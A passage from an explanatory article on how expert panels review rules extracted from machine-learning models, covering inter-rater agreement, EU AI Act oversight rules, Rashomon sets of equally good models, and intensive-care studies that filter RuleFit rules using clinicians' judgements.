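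$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two experts who each kept 84 of the 100 rules at random would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the 100, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.731)/(1 − 0.731) = 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the experts agree on deleting only six of the 26 rules that at least one of them wants to delete.

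*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels. It replaces $p_o$ with the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If three experts split two to one, for example, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

Kappa also depends on how common deletions are. If each expert had deleted half of the rules and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60. For this reason, the anesthesia study introduces an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.73 for the table above. Since the same decisions can give a kappa of 0.26 and an AC1 of 0.73, it is best to report the four counts as well.

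A percentage alone is even less informative. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026) report that experts agreed with 82% of their model's indications of which factors mattered. Without an estimate of chance agreement, it is hard to tell whether 82% is impressive.

### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Specialists often agree less than one might expect. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites kappas of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for staff identifying pneumonia from X-ray reports. The study itself examined how such disagreement affects models.

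Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 records of intensive-care patients from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave the doses of two drugs and four measurements, such as heart rate. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from another data set. Half of these records came from patients within an hour of leaving intensive care alive, and half from patients within an hour of dying there.

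Cohen's kappa for pairs of classifiers ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, with a mean of 0.255, which Sylolypavan and colleagues call "minimal" agreement. The classifiers agreed less about patients who left intensive care alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died there (0.267).

These figures describe classifiers trained on only 60 cases, so some of the disagreement must come from poor learning. When the researchers tested each classifier against its own consultant's ratings, F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. However, they found similar disagreement in the consultants' original ratings, so poor learning can't be the whole explanation.

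The researchers then trained one classifier on the majority rating of all 11 consultants, and another on the majority rating of only those whose ratings were "learnable", meaning that a classifier could reproduce them with an F1 above 0.7. On the new patients, the first classifier reached an F1 of 0.254. The second reached 0.438, which was better than almost every individual consultant's classifier. The researchers conclude that a panel should check how consistent its members are before taking a vote.

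The scoring weakens this result. Only an A was correct for a patient who survived and only an E for one who died, so every B, C or D counted as an error. Guessing between A and E would have scored about 0.5, more than either consensus. A majority that gives cautious middle ratings scores badly even if its judgement is sound. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the selected consultants did only slightly better than the full panel.

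Sylolypavan and colleagues also doubt that a panel can defer to its best member. They didn't know which consultants were senior, so they checked whether the classifiers that best reproduced their own consultant's ratings also did best on new patients. The correlation was 0.51 in the main test and −0.51 in the more lenient one. This is only indirect evidence about seniority, because a doctor can be consistent without being experienced.

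Sylolypavan and colleagues' other objection to voting is more convincing. They think that differences between experts may be valid and clinically useful, and a majority vote discards them. For example, consultants 2 and 8 both gave consistent ratings but used the scale differently. Consultant 2 rated 10% of the patients E and 3% C, while consultant 8 rated 2% E and 37% C. Their classifiers had a kappa of just 0.27. This supports Schlegel and colleagues' claim that differences between experts are worth examining.

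A panel reviewing rules could test consistency by showing each expert some rules twice, much as Sylolypavan and colleagues propose for patient records. However, an expert who deletes every rule that mentions age would pass this test even if some of those rules were correct. Planting false rules among the real ones would help test whether the expert's judgments are correct as well as consistent.

### A blinded review and an unblinded one

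*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used several parts of such a protocol. The neural network in the study recommends insulin doses, and a second program explains each dose by listing the factors that raised or lowered it. A panel of three experts reviewed these explanations repeatedly, and engineers turned the panel's objections into constraints on the explanation program. One constraint stops the program from attributing a lower dose to a rise in blood sugar.

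Three endocrinologists with 8, 10 and 21 years of experience then compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases, half of them from other hospitals. They saw the versions in shuffled order without knowing which was which, and a majority vote decided whether each item was correct.

| Items judged correct | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| The factor matters | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| The factor and its direction are right | 63.3% | 79.8% |
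| The factor, its direction and its size are right | 52.5% | 74.3% |

This is good evidence that the final explanations match medical opinion better. But if any raters had also sat on the panel that shaped the constraints, they would have been looking for the same faults, so hiding which version they were rating would not have made them independent.

Blinding also cannot solve the problem that the constraints changed the explanations but not the insulin model. The program chooses each explanation by balancing how well it fits the model against how well it obeys the constraints, so adding constraints can never improve the fit and may worsen it. The model may have given a lower dose after a rise in blood sugar, and the final explanations would be less likely to show this. *Evaluating Explainability* recommends measuring plausibility and fidelity separately for this reason. A panel can judge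 plausibility, but measuring fidelity requires running the model.

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated 50 explanations of a model's predictions about whether intensive-care patients would die. The physicians were not blinded, so they could see whether each patient had died and whether the model had been right. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.29 to 0.67 across the seven qualities they rated. Knowing the outcomes may have pushed all three physicians' ratings in the same direction, in which case their agreement overstates how independent their judgements were.

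The physicians also differed in how readily they judged that an explanation raised a safety concern. Kappa for these judgments was 0.65 for one pair but at most 0.40 for the pairs that included the third reviewer. A majority flagged 56% of the cases, but that figure could have been quite different if someone else had been the third reviewer. Yu and colleagues say that the explanations contained errors, such as describing normal temperatures as fever, and that they need to correct these and repeat the study with blinded raters.

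### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require blind review or any other specific safeguard against this bias.

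The EU AI Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

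A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so they need not be very independent. Nothing in Article 14 requires a second person to check a rule that an expert has deleted from a medical or maintenance model.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

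It is also unclear how authorities will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is. A checklist can confirm that two people signed off on a decision, but someone would have to plant mistakes to find out whether the second person catches any that the first one missed.

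## The view that rules should be tested against several models

A whole panel can approve a rule that appears only because of chance in one network's training. Training starts from random weights and presents the cases in random order. Changing the *seed*, the number that fixes these random choices, usually produces a network that is about as accurate but makes some different predictions. Schlegel and colleagues note that rule sets from such networks overlap only partly, and that some of the rules don't reflect the real problem. They therefore want experts to confirm extracted rules on several trained models.

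### What retraining changes

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his worry that two such models can lead people to different conclusions about how the world works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation of one model then describes an arbitrary choice among many. It cites work in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite effects.

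Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. In one pool of image classifiers with different starting weights but no other differences, accuracy averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Across the experiments, equally accurate networks disagreed about some cases, and networks that agreed on a case could rely on different features. Different starting weights often caused the most disagreement. Reordering the training cases tended to produce fairly consistent predictions, so a test that varied only the order would make rules look more robust than they are.

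The explanation program also adds randomness, but apparently much less than retraining the model does. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), feature importance varied widely between five models trained with different seeds, but far less when the researchers reran the explanation program on one model with five seeds.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 ensembles of boosted trees, all within 2% of each other in performance, and 32 graph networks that predict a car's next action from the objects around it. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between rankings of feature importance averaged 0.32 for the tree ensembles and 0.07 for the networks. The top few features were mostly the same across the tree ensembles, though.

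These studies measured feature importance. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, looked at the rules themselves. They split a galaxy data set into training and test data in five ways and extracted nine rules each time.

| Method | Rules found in all five splits | Share of variation explained on test data |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0 | 85% |
| SIRUS | 2 | 74% |
| MOSS | 4 | 83% |

SIRUS grows trees on many random samples of the data and keeps the rules that appear most often. MOSS also counts how often each rule appears, but it chooses the most accurate set of rules whose total count is high enough. On 30 data sets, MOSS's more stable setting explained 2% less variation than the most accurate rival method and nearly tripled stability, so a rule list can become much more repeatable with little loss of accuracy.

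Liu and Mazumder's experiment changed the training data as well as the seed. The count also treats "above 80 °C" and "above 81 °C" as different rules, even if they flag the same machines. Extracting a new list from each model and looking for matches therefore understates agreement. It makes more sense to keep one list fixed and check whether other models' behavior matches its rules.

### A procedure for the test

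Schlegel and colleagues give no measure for confirming a rule on several models and don't say how many models an expert needs. Their example compares two stages in the training of one network, not separately trained models. The following procedure would fill the gap, but it hasn't been tested.

1. Freeze the verified rules, so that nobody can adjust them to the models' answers.
2. Train new models that differ in seed, data sample and architecture, changing one thing at a time where possible. Keep those that are about as accurate as the original, and leave out the original itself, since the rules came from it.
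3. For each rule and each model, find the held-out cases that the rule covers and compute $F$, the share that receive the rule's prediction from the model. (This is fidelity restricted to the covered cases.)
4. Compute $B$, the share of *all* held-out cases that receive this prediction, and subtract it from $F$. Otherwise a rule that predicts the most common outcome would pass trivially.
5. Move covered cases just across each threshold in the rule and count how often the model's prediction changes. For comparison, move them equally far without crossing the threshold.

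The easiest ways to get varied models are to change the random seed and to train on random samples of the data. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) also mentions methods that deliberately search for different but equally good networks, for instance by perturbing the weights.

Testing a rule on a few models gives only a rough idea of how widely it holds. If 55% of all the models that such training could produce followed a rule, five models chosen at random would all follow it about 5% of the time. Five models can therefore all follow a rule that many of the others don't. For 20 models chosen at random to all follow a rule about 5% of the time, 86% of all the possible models would have to follow it.

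### Three rules and five models

Suppose a plant has 1,000 held-out records and three verified rules. The heat rule covers 50 records and predicts a fault if a machine is above 80 °C. The vibration rule covers 20 records and also predicts a fault. The new-machine rule covers 400 records and predicts no fault if a machine is less than two years old. The table shows $F$, with the difference $F - B$ in percentage points in brackets.

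| Model | Difference from the original network | Faults predicted overall | Heat rule | Vibration rule | New-machine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed | 8% | 94% (+86) | 90% (+82) | 93% (+1) |
| 2 | Seed | 10% | 92% (+82) | 20% (+10) | 91% (+1) |
| 3 | Data sample | 9% | 96% (+87) | 85% (+76) | 90% (−1) |
| 4 | Data sample | 7% | 90% (+83) | 15% (+8) | 94% (+1) |
| 5 | Boosted trees | 11% | 94% (+83) | 80% (+69) | 90% (+1) |

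All five models follow the heat rule, three follow the vibration rule, and none follows the new-machine rule. The models predict no fault for roughly 90% of all machines, and whether a machine is new makes almost no difference. Without the subtraction, the new-machine rule would therefore look about as good as the heat rule.

The subtraction has a flaw of its own. Model 1 predicts no fault for 92% of all records, so even if it cleared every new machine, the difference would be only 8 points. Dividing by the largest possible difference solves this:

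$$\frac{F-B}{1-B}$$

This is the same correction as in Cohen's kappa. For model 1 it gives 0.93 for the heat rule and 0.13 for the new-machine rule, and it would give 1 if the model cleared every new machine.

The threshold test uses the twelve machines covered by the heat rule that are between 80 and 84 °C. Changing their recorded temperature to 79 °C changes the prediction for eight to ten of them in models 1 to 4, but for only two in model 5. Model 5 may recognise hot machines by something that accompanies heat, such as a heavy load, or it may have a lower threshold, which a larger change in temperature would reveal. However, larger changes are more likely to produce implausible cases, which TREPAN can also generate.

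An expert can add most on the vibration rule. Models 1 and 2 differ only in their seed, so the training data evidently don't determine whether to follow the rule, but an engineer who knows the machines might be able to decide. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to make conflicting models agree, such as correcting labels that no good model can predict and adjusting pairs of models where they differ. These methods could help a company that needs consistent decisions, but it should test the rules before using them, because agreement produced this way isn't evidence for a rule.

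A rule that no model follows may still be true. The earlier rule about pumps that have run dry was correct, although the training data included too few such pumps for the network to learn it. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask where a rule came from, since an expert who added it from experience may have good grounds for it.

### Listing every good model

Retraining produces only some of the models that fit the data well. The full collection is the *Rashomon set*. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ that measures error, and a best model $f^*$, it is

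$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the analyst is willing to tolerate. Nobody can list this set for a large neural network, but for small decision trees a program can.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this with a program called TreeFARMS in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. A tree's loss is the share of cases it misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, and the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss. If the best tree has a loss of 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains every tree with a loss of up to 0.21.

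With only ten yes-or-no features and four levels of questions, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees, so TreeFARMS can't try them all. It builds trees piece by piece and computes the lowest score each partial tree could reach once finished. If that score is over the limit, the program discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also stores subtrees with the same score together, which saves a lot of memory.

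Five retrained models that agree may all come from a small part of the set of good models. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrained on random parts of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods weren't good enough to belong to the set.

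Listing the set also covers small changes to the data. Xin and colleagues prove that if $K$ of $n$ records are removed, the best tree for the remaining records is already in the original set, provided that the relative tolerance is at least

$$\frac{2K}{n \, L(f^*)}$$

If the best tree scores 0.20, a tolerance of 10% is enough to cover the removal of any 1% of the records.

TreeFARMS returns trees in no particular order, and the analyst has to guess a suitable tolerance beforehand. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, a newer program that produces the best trees first, can stop at any time and is up to 100 times faster. Like TreeFARMS, it needs yes-or-no features and becomes impractical for deep trees.

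Arslan and colleagues also tested how many trees an analyst needs to find the most important features. They compared the top five features according to the best 100 trees with the top five according to the best 10,000, and the two lists largely matched on 26 of 29 data sets. With only the best tree, they largely matched on 19. The full ranking of features was less stable. It was similar on 17 data sets with 100 trees and on five with one tree.

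With such a list, an analyst could replace the vote of five models with a count over all good trees, at least for rules simple enough to fit in small trees. People also need a way to look through the list. *TIMBERTREK* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that displays the trees as rings around a centre. Each ring segment is a condition, and a path outwards is a rule, such as "if there are no juvenile offences and more than three prior offences, predict reoffending." The size of a segment shows how many trees lie beyond it.

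One of their examples contains 1,365 decision trees with 5,384 paths, all predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. All the trees use the number of prior offences, and more than half split on it first. An imagined user searches for trees that use neither age nor sex, finds 33, and picks a simple and accurate one. Other features may still carry information about age, so the search doesn't guarantee that age has no influence. Although the data are real, the user is not, so the example doesn't show that experts choose well.

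### Choosing a model instead of editing one

Instead of pruning, an expert can search a Rashomon set for trees that don't use age or sex. Every tree in the set has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum, so the expert knows this limit before choosing one, whereas the drop in accuracy from deleting a rule can only be found afterwards.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, extended this to the models made of curves that GAM Changer edits. These have infinitely many good versions, so a program can't list them. But near the best model, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance in any direction, so the weights of the good models fill a region shaped roughly like an ellipsoid. If $\omega_c$ is its centre and the matrix $Q$ describes its shape, a model with weights $\omega$ is inside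 if

$$(\omega - \omega_c)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

When an expert redraws a curve, the software checks whether the resulting model is still inside the region. If it isn't, the software finds the closest model that is. In a model of diabetes, the curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60. Within a tolerance of 1%, the software could replace it with a curve that fell steadily. It could not fully make two other edits that would have removed the jump, and the closest models kept a small part of it. GAM Changer would have made either of those edits in full, but with no guarantee that the model still performed well.

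The same method can show whether an odd pattern is an accident. One model of intensive-care patients had a sharp dip in the curve for a measure of lung function. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid and found the dip in 7,012. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards at that point instead. Only about 0.01% of the patients were in that range, so the data hardly constrained the curve there. This check would have been useful for the sepsis model's curve at very low blood pressures, where data were also scarce.

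However, the limit on accuracy loss can force an expert to keep a spurious rule, because accuracy is measured on the same past data that can make the rule look good. In the earlier example with 1,000 maintenance records, deleting the site-code rule lowered the number of correct answers from 964 to 940, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. If the full list were the best available and the tolerance were one percentage point, the expert's version would fall outside the set, and she would have to keep a rule that she had good reason to delete. Choosing within the set works well when similarly accurate models differ on a pattern, but it doesn't let the expert reject a pattern that the data strongly support.

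### Models that share a mistake

The main objection to this approach is that models trained on the same data learn the same confounder. All five models in the example would probably follow the site-code rule, because the code did predict faults in the records. Changing the code on a record would also change the prediction, so the rule would pass every step of the test. Agreement between models shows that a pattern is stable, but not that it is true. Agreement among experts who share a bias has the same weakness.

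Models can agree simply because the features they use are correlated. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, describe a data set with two perfectly correlated features. Two good models that each use a different one of these features make identical predictions, so comparing them adds no information. In their experiments on assigning causes of death, combining varied models trained on the same data made unstable predictions more stable only if the models disagreed enough. They conclude that combining models in this way is not yet a general substitute for training on different parts of the data.

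Even random parts of one data set contain the same confounder, so the test also needs data from another site or period. Disagreement between models can also be hard to interpret. When Spieker and colleagues' models gave different reasons for a correct prediction, the researchers couldn't tell whether all the reasons were sound or some were spurious, and they suggest experiments with altered scenes. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes a cleaner test. The researchers planted spurious features in the training data, then used test data without them. A model that had learned the planted features would do badly on the test data, even if it agreed with other models.

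It matters whether the new data serve to run the old models, to train new ones, or to check the rules directly. The second plant from the earlier example, where the site code has nothing to do with faults, shows the difference. (The figures are again invented.)

| Test | Heat rule | Site-code rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained at the first plant, run on its held-out records | 5 of 5 follow it | 5 of 5 follow it |
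| The same models, run on the second plant's records | 5 of 5 follow it | 5 of 5 follow it |
| New models, trained and run on the second plant's records | 5 of 5 follow it | 0 of 5 follow it |
| Alarms that are correct at the second plant | 45 of 50 | 1 of 30 |

Running the old models on new records does not expose the confounder, because the models still rely on it. The site-code rule fails only when the second plant's actual faults are used in the test, either to train new models or to check the rule directly. The direct check takes less work and needs no models. Training new models also shows whether a program would find the pattern again without having seen the first plant.

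If the company had no second plant, it could use records from a later period, ideally after a change that might break the link, such as moving the machines to another hall. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends this idea by formalising the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two models when both fit the observed data. Adding more records does not help if the rival explanations make the same predictions for them.

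Testing a rule at a second site helps only if the confounder is absent there or works differently. The asthma rule might well survive a test at another hospital, because that hospital would probably also send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. New models trained there would learn the rule again. Someone would need records of asthma patients who didn't get that care to show that the rule is misleading, or would have to know, as the doctors did, why so few asthma patients died.

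## Do rules filtered by experts predict better on new data?

If experts know which patterns will hold beyond the training data, a rule list they have filtered should predict better than the original list on patients from a later year or another hospital. This is the first question on which the four views disagree. People who trust experts expect this improvement, while people who worry about experts' biases expect them to delete true rules along with spurious ones, which would leave the list no better or even worse. Three studies have tested this, all in intensive care with panels of clinicians, so they offer little evidence about engineers, fraud analysts or an expert working alone.

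### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used records of 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. They trained RuleFit on 70% of the cases to predict which patients would die in hospital. The model used 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and a coma score, and reduced about 2,000 candidate rules to 126. On the remaining cases, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of deaths and of survivors it classified correctly) was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

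Fifteen clinicians then rated all 126 rules on a website, one at a time and in random order. For each rule, they saw the typical value and range of every variable among the patients it covered, next to the same figures for all patients. They judged on a five-point scale whether belonging to this group lowers or raises the risk of death, without seeing how many of these patients had died. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule.

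The researchers averaged the answers for each rule and ranked the rules from lowest to highest perceived risk. They ranked them again by the share of covered patients who had actually died. The *delta rank* is the difference:

$$\Delta\text{Rank} = \text{Rank}_{\text{data}} - \text{Rank}_{\text{clinicians}}$$

A rule that came 30th by death rate and 79th by the clinicians' answers would have a delta rank of 30 − 79 = −49, the value of the rule whose danger the clinicians overestimated most. The paper's methods section reverses the subtraction, but its table of disputed rules uses the order shown here. Because the method uses ranks, clinicians don't have to estimate death rates, which few people do well. But if many rules have nearly the same death rate, a tiny difference in risk can move a rule many places.

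The clinicians' ratings mostly matched the data. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by these ratings, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next.

In the *hard* version of the method, the researchers sorted the rules into bands by the absolute size of the delta rank and built a series of models, each without the next most disputed band. The *soft* version keeps every rule but shrinks the weights of disputed rules more. It adds this penalty to the prediction error when fitting the weights $c_k$:

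$$\lambda \sum_k \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta\text{Rank}_k|}{\text{SD}_k + 4\,\text{SD}_{\max}}\right) c_k^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall penalty and $\gamma$ sets the clinicians' influence. $\text{SD}_k$ is the spread of their answers on rule $k$, and $\text{SD}_{\max}$ is the largest spread for any rule. A dispute therefore counts more when the clinicians agree among themselves, but the added constant limits this effect to 20%.

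### What the disagreements exposed

The researchers examined the twelve most disputed rules, six in each direction. One covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians thought these patients were in great danger, yet relatively few had died. This was because the database gave the lowest possible score to intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe, when nobody could assess their responsiveness. The team that maintains the database confirmed this.

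The original data did not record intubation, but the researchers could reconstruct it from a later release. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. A low score therefore meant something different in each group, but the model had averaged their risks.

Two other disputed rules covered patients whose ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air they breathed was above about 337 in one rule and 342 in the other. A high ratio is healthy, so the clinicians rated these patients as low-risk, but they died more often than that rating implied. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Both thresholds were just above this average, so the rules excluded everyone with a filled-in value and covered only patients with a measured ratio.

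About 60% of patients with a measured ratio were intubated, compared with about 6% of those without one. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those intubated died, as did 4.6% of the rest. The clinicians were right about the physiology, while the model was using the ratio as a sign of intubation. The researchers knew where to look because the clinicians and the model disagreed, but they got part of the explanation from Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had noticed in earlier work that filling in missing oxygen ratios misleads models.

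In other cases, Gennatas and colleagues concluded that the clinicians were wrong. The clinicians had overestimated the danger of old age in patients over about 74 whose other signs were good, and had underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, although earlier research links both to higher mortality.

By this account, the clinicians had misjudged six of the twelve most disputed rules, two about age and four about urea or bilirubin. The filter uses only the size of the disagreement, so it deletes a true rule about urea as readily as a spurious one about oxygen. Averaging the clinicians' answers doesn't correct this if all fifteen underrate urea.

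### Where the gain appeared

The researchers tested the filtered models on three sets of patients. The first was the 30% of the original records that they had held back. Deleting disputed rules unsurprisingly lowered the AUC on these records, because RuleFit had selected those rules for how well they predicted deaths in records of the same kind.

The second set contained the original patients, but many values had been regenerated from the raw records, which changed, for example, the distribution of heart rates. The third contained new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had switched record-keeping software. On both sets, deleting the most disputed rules raised the AUC. Deleting all but the 53 least disputed rules lowered it again, presumably because too little information remained.

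Gennatas and colleagues plot these AUCs without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They report that it was statistically significant on later data (p = 0.001). The test compares models trained on repeated random samples of patients from one hospital, all using the same clinicians' answers. It shows that the gain does not depend on which patients were drawn, but not whether it would occur with another panel or at another hospital.

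They also found that models restricted to the less disputed rules reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. But the 400 patients were enough only to set the weights of existing rules. RuleFit had already used some 17,000 patients to find the 126 rules, and the delta ranks also depend on death rates in the large data set. A hospital with 400 patients and no rules therefore could not expect the same result.

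The researchers also trained and tested models on the newer data alone, and there the filtered rules had no advantage. So the filter helps only when the test data differ from the training data. The comparison doesn't establish that the clinicians' knowledge causes the improvement, because a shorter list is a simpler model, and simpler models often perform better on changed data regardless of which rules are removed.

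The soft version comes closer to separating the two explanations. With $\gamma = 0$ the formula becomes ridge regression, a standard automatic method that shrinks all weights by the same principle and doesn't use the clinicians' answers. Performance on the newer data improved when $\gamma$ was above zero, which is some evidence that the answers themselves matter. However, raising $\gamma$ also makes the total penalty heavier, so a fair test would compare the best ridge model with the best model that uses the clinicians' answers, with $\lambda$ chosen separately for each. The researchers varied both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ but describe the result only as an improvement.

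Gennatas and colleagues also describe a practical difficulty with the method. Someone has to decide how much to trust the clinicians, usually by trying several settings on held-out data. If those data resemble the training data, the best setting will be no filtering, because filtering only hurts there. A hospital therefore needs records from the changed conditions to choose how much to filter. If it has enough of them, it could train on them directly, which removed the advantage of filtering in the comparison above.

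### Taking children off ventilators

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether a child will come off the ventilator 12 hours later and stay off it for at least 48 hours. It makes a prediction every four hours from vital signs, ventilator settings and other records. The data covered 1,436 intubations in two children's intensive-care units, and the researchers trained the model on 80% of those from the first unit.

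RuleFit kept 46 rules, which 25 clinicians rated: 12 senior doctors, seven doctors in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists. Half of the clinicians finished within 20 minutes. The researchers then divided each rule's delta rank by the standard deviation of the answers, so that rules score higher when the clinicians agree more.

This division has a large effect without the constant that Gennatas and colleagues added. One rule was ranked 22nd by the data and 13th by the clinicians, a gap of only nine places, but it scored 31 because the clinicians' answers were so uniform. Another rule had a gap of 22 places but scored 21 because the answers varied more. The beliefs that clinicians share most widely therefore have the most influence, whether or not they are true.

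They tested one soft version and six hard ones, which dropped between one and 11 of the most disputed rules.

| Model | AUC, first unit | AUC, second unit | Gain at second unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, all 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | – |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
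| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

In the study's summary, the researchers compare RuleFit with the version they call the best-performing, which dropped three rules. They identified that version by its scores on the test data, and acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing between versions. Choosing this way inflates the result only slightly. All seven versions beat RuleFit at the second unit, by 0.005 on average. The version with three rules dropped also had the highest AUC of the seven at the first unit, so someone who had already decided to filter would have picked it from the first unit's results alone.

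A more serious problem is that the researchers changed the weights as well as filtering the rules. The original model used weights from the lasso, but they refitted every filtered version with ridge regression. They do not report a ridge model with all 46 rules. The version with a single rule removed already achieved more than three quarters of the largest gain. Either that rule was very harmful or the new weights produced much of the gain, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

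The rule covered children who had been on the ventilator for exactly 12 hours and were less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data came off successfully in the time allowed, so the rule ranked last, while the clinicians placed it 43rd of 46. The success rate was 0.2 in the first unit's test data and 0.4 at the second unit, so the zero was evidently a fluke or peculiar to the training patients. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the rule, taking the 12 hours as a sign that somebody already considered the child ready. If so, the clinicians may have been right to object, but for the wrong reason. A program could also have caught this rule by checking it on a few held-out patients from the first unit.

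The researchers also stress that AUC fell less between the two units for the filtered models, by 0.013 to 0.017 instead of 0.026. A smaller drop does not by itself show better prediction, because a model that guessed at random would have no drop. Part of the difference here comes from the filtered models doing worse at the first unit. For the version without seven rules, the drop was 0.013 smaller, of which 0.0075 came from lower AUC at the first unit and 0.0055 from higher AUC at the second.

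The first unit's results also make it less certain that filtering helps whenever the patient population changes. The researchers had split its records by date, and infections were the main diagnosis in 13% of the training cases but 31% of the test cases. Filtering still lowered the AUC there, and the drop was significant when seven or more rules were removed.

An AUC of 0.799 instead of 0.791 means the model correctly orders about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful case. Digitale and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to matter clinically. They also note that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the breathing tube, because it counts children whom nobody tried to take off the ventilator as failures. Clinicians are probably good at judging rules about their own decisions, so a gain here might not carry over to outcomes that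 nobody chooses.

### An early-warning system with 180 rules

The largest gain comes from *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, July 2026), which describes a system that warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen up to three hours ahead. The researchers trained a random forest on second-by-second vital signs from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, where 1,702 patients contributed 627,958 hours of monitoring. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes the monitors.

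The forest yielded 3,198 rules. The lasso reduced them to 389, and 180 remained after expert review. The system raises an alarm if any rule applies.

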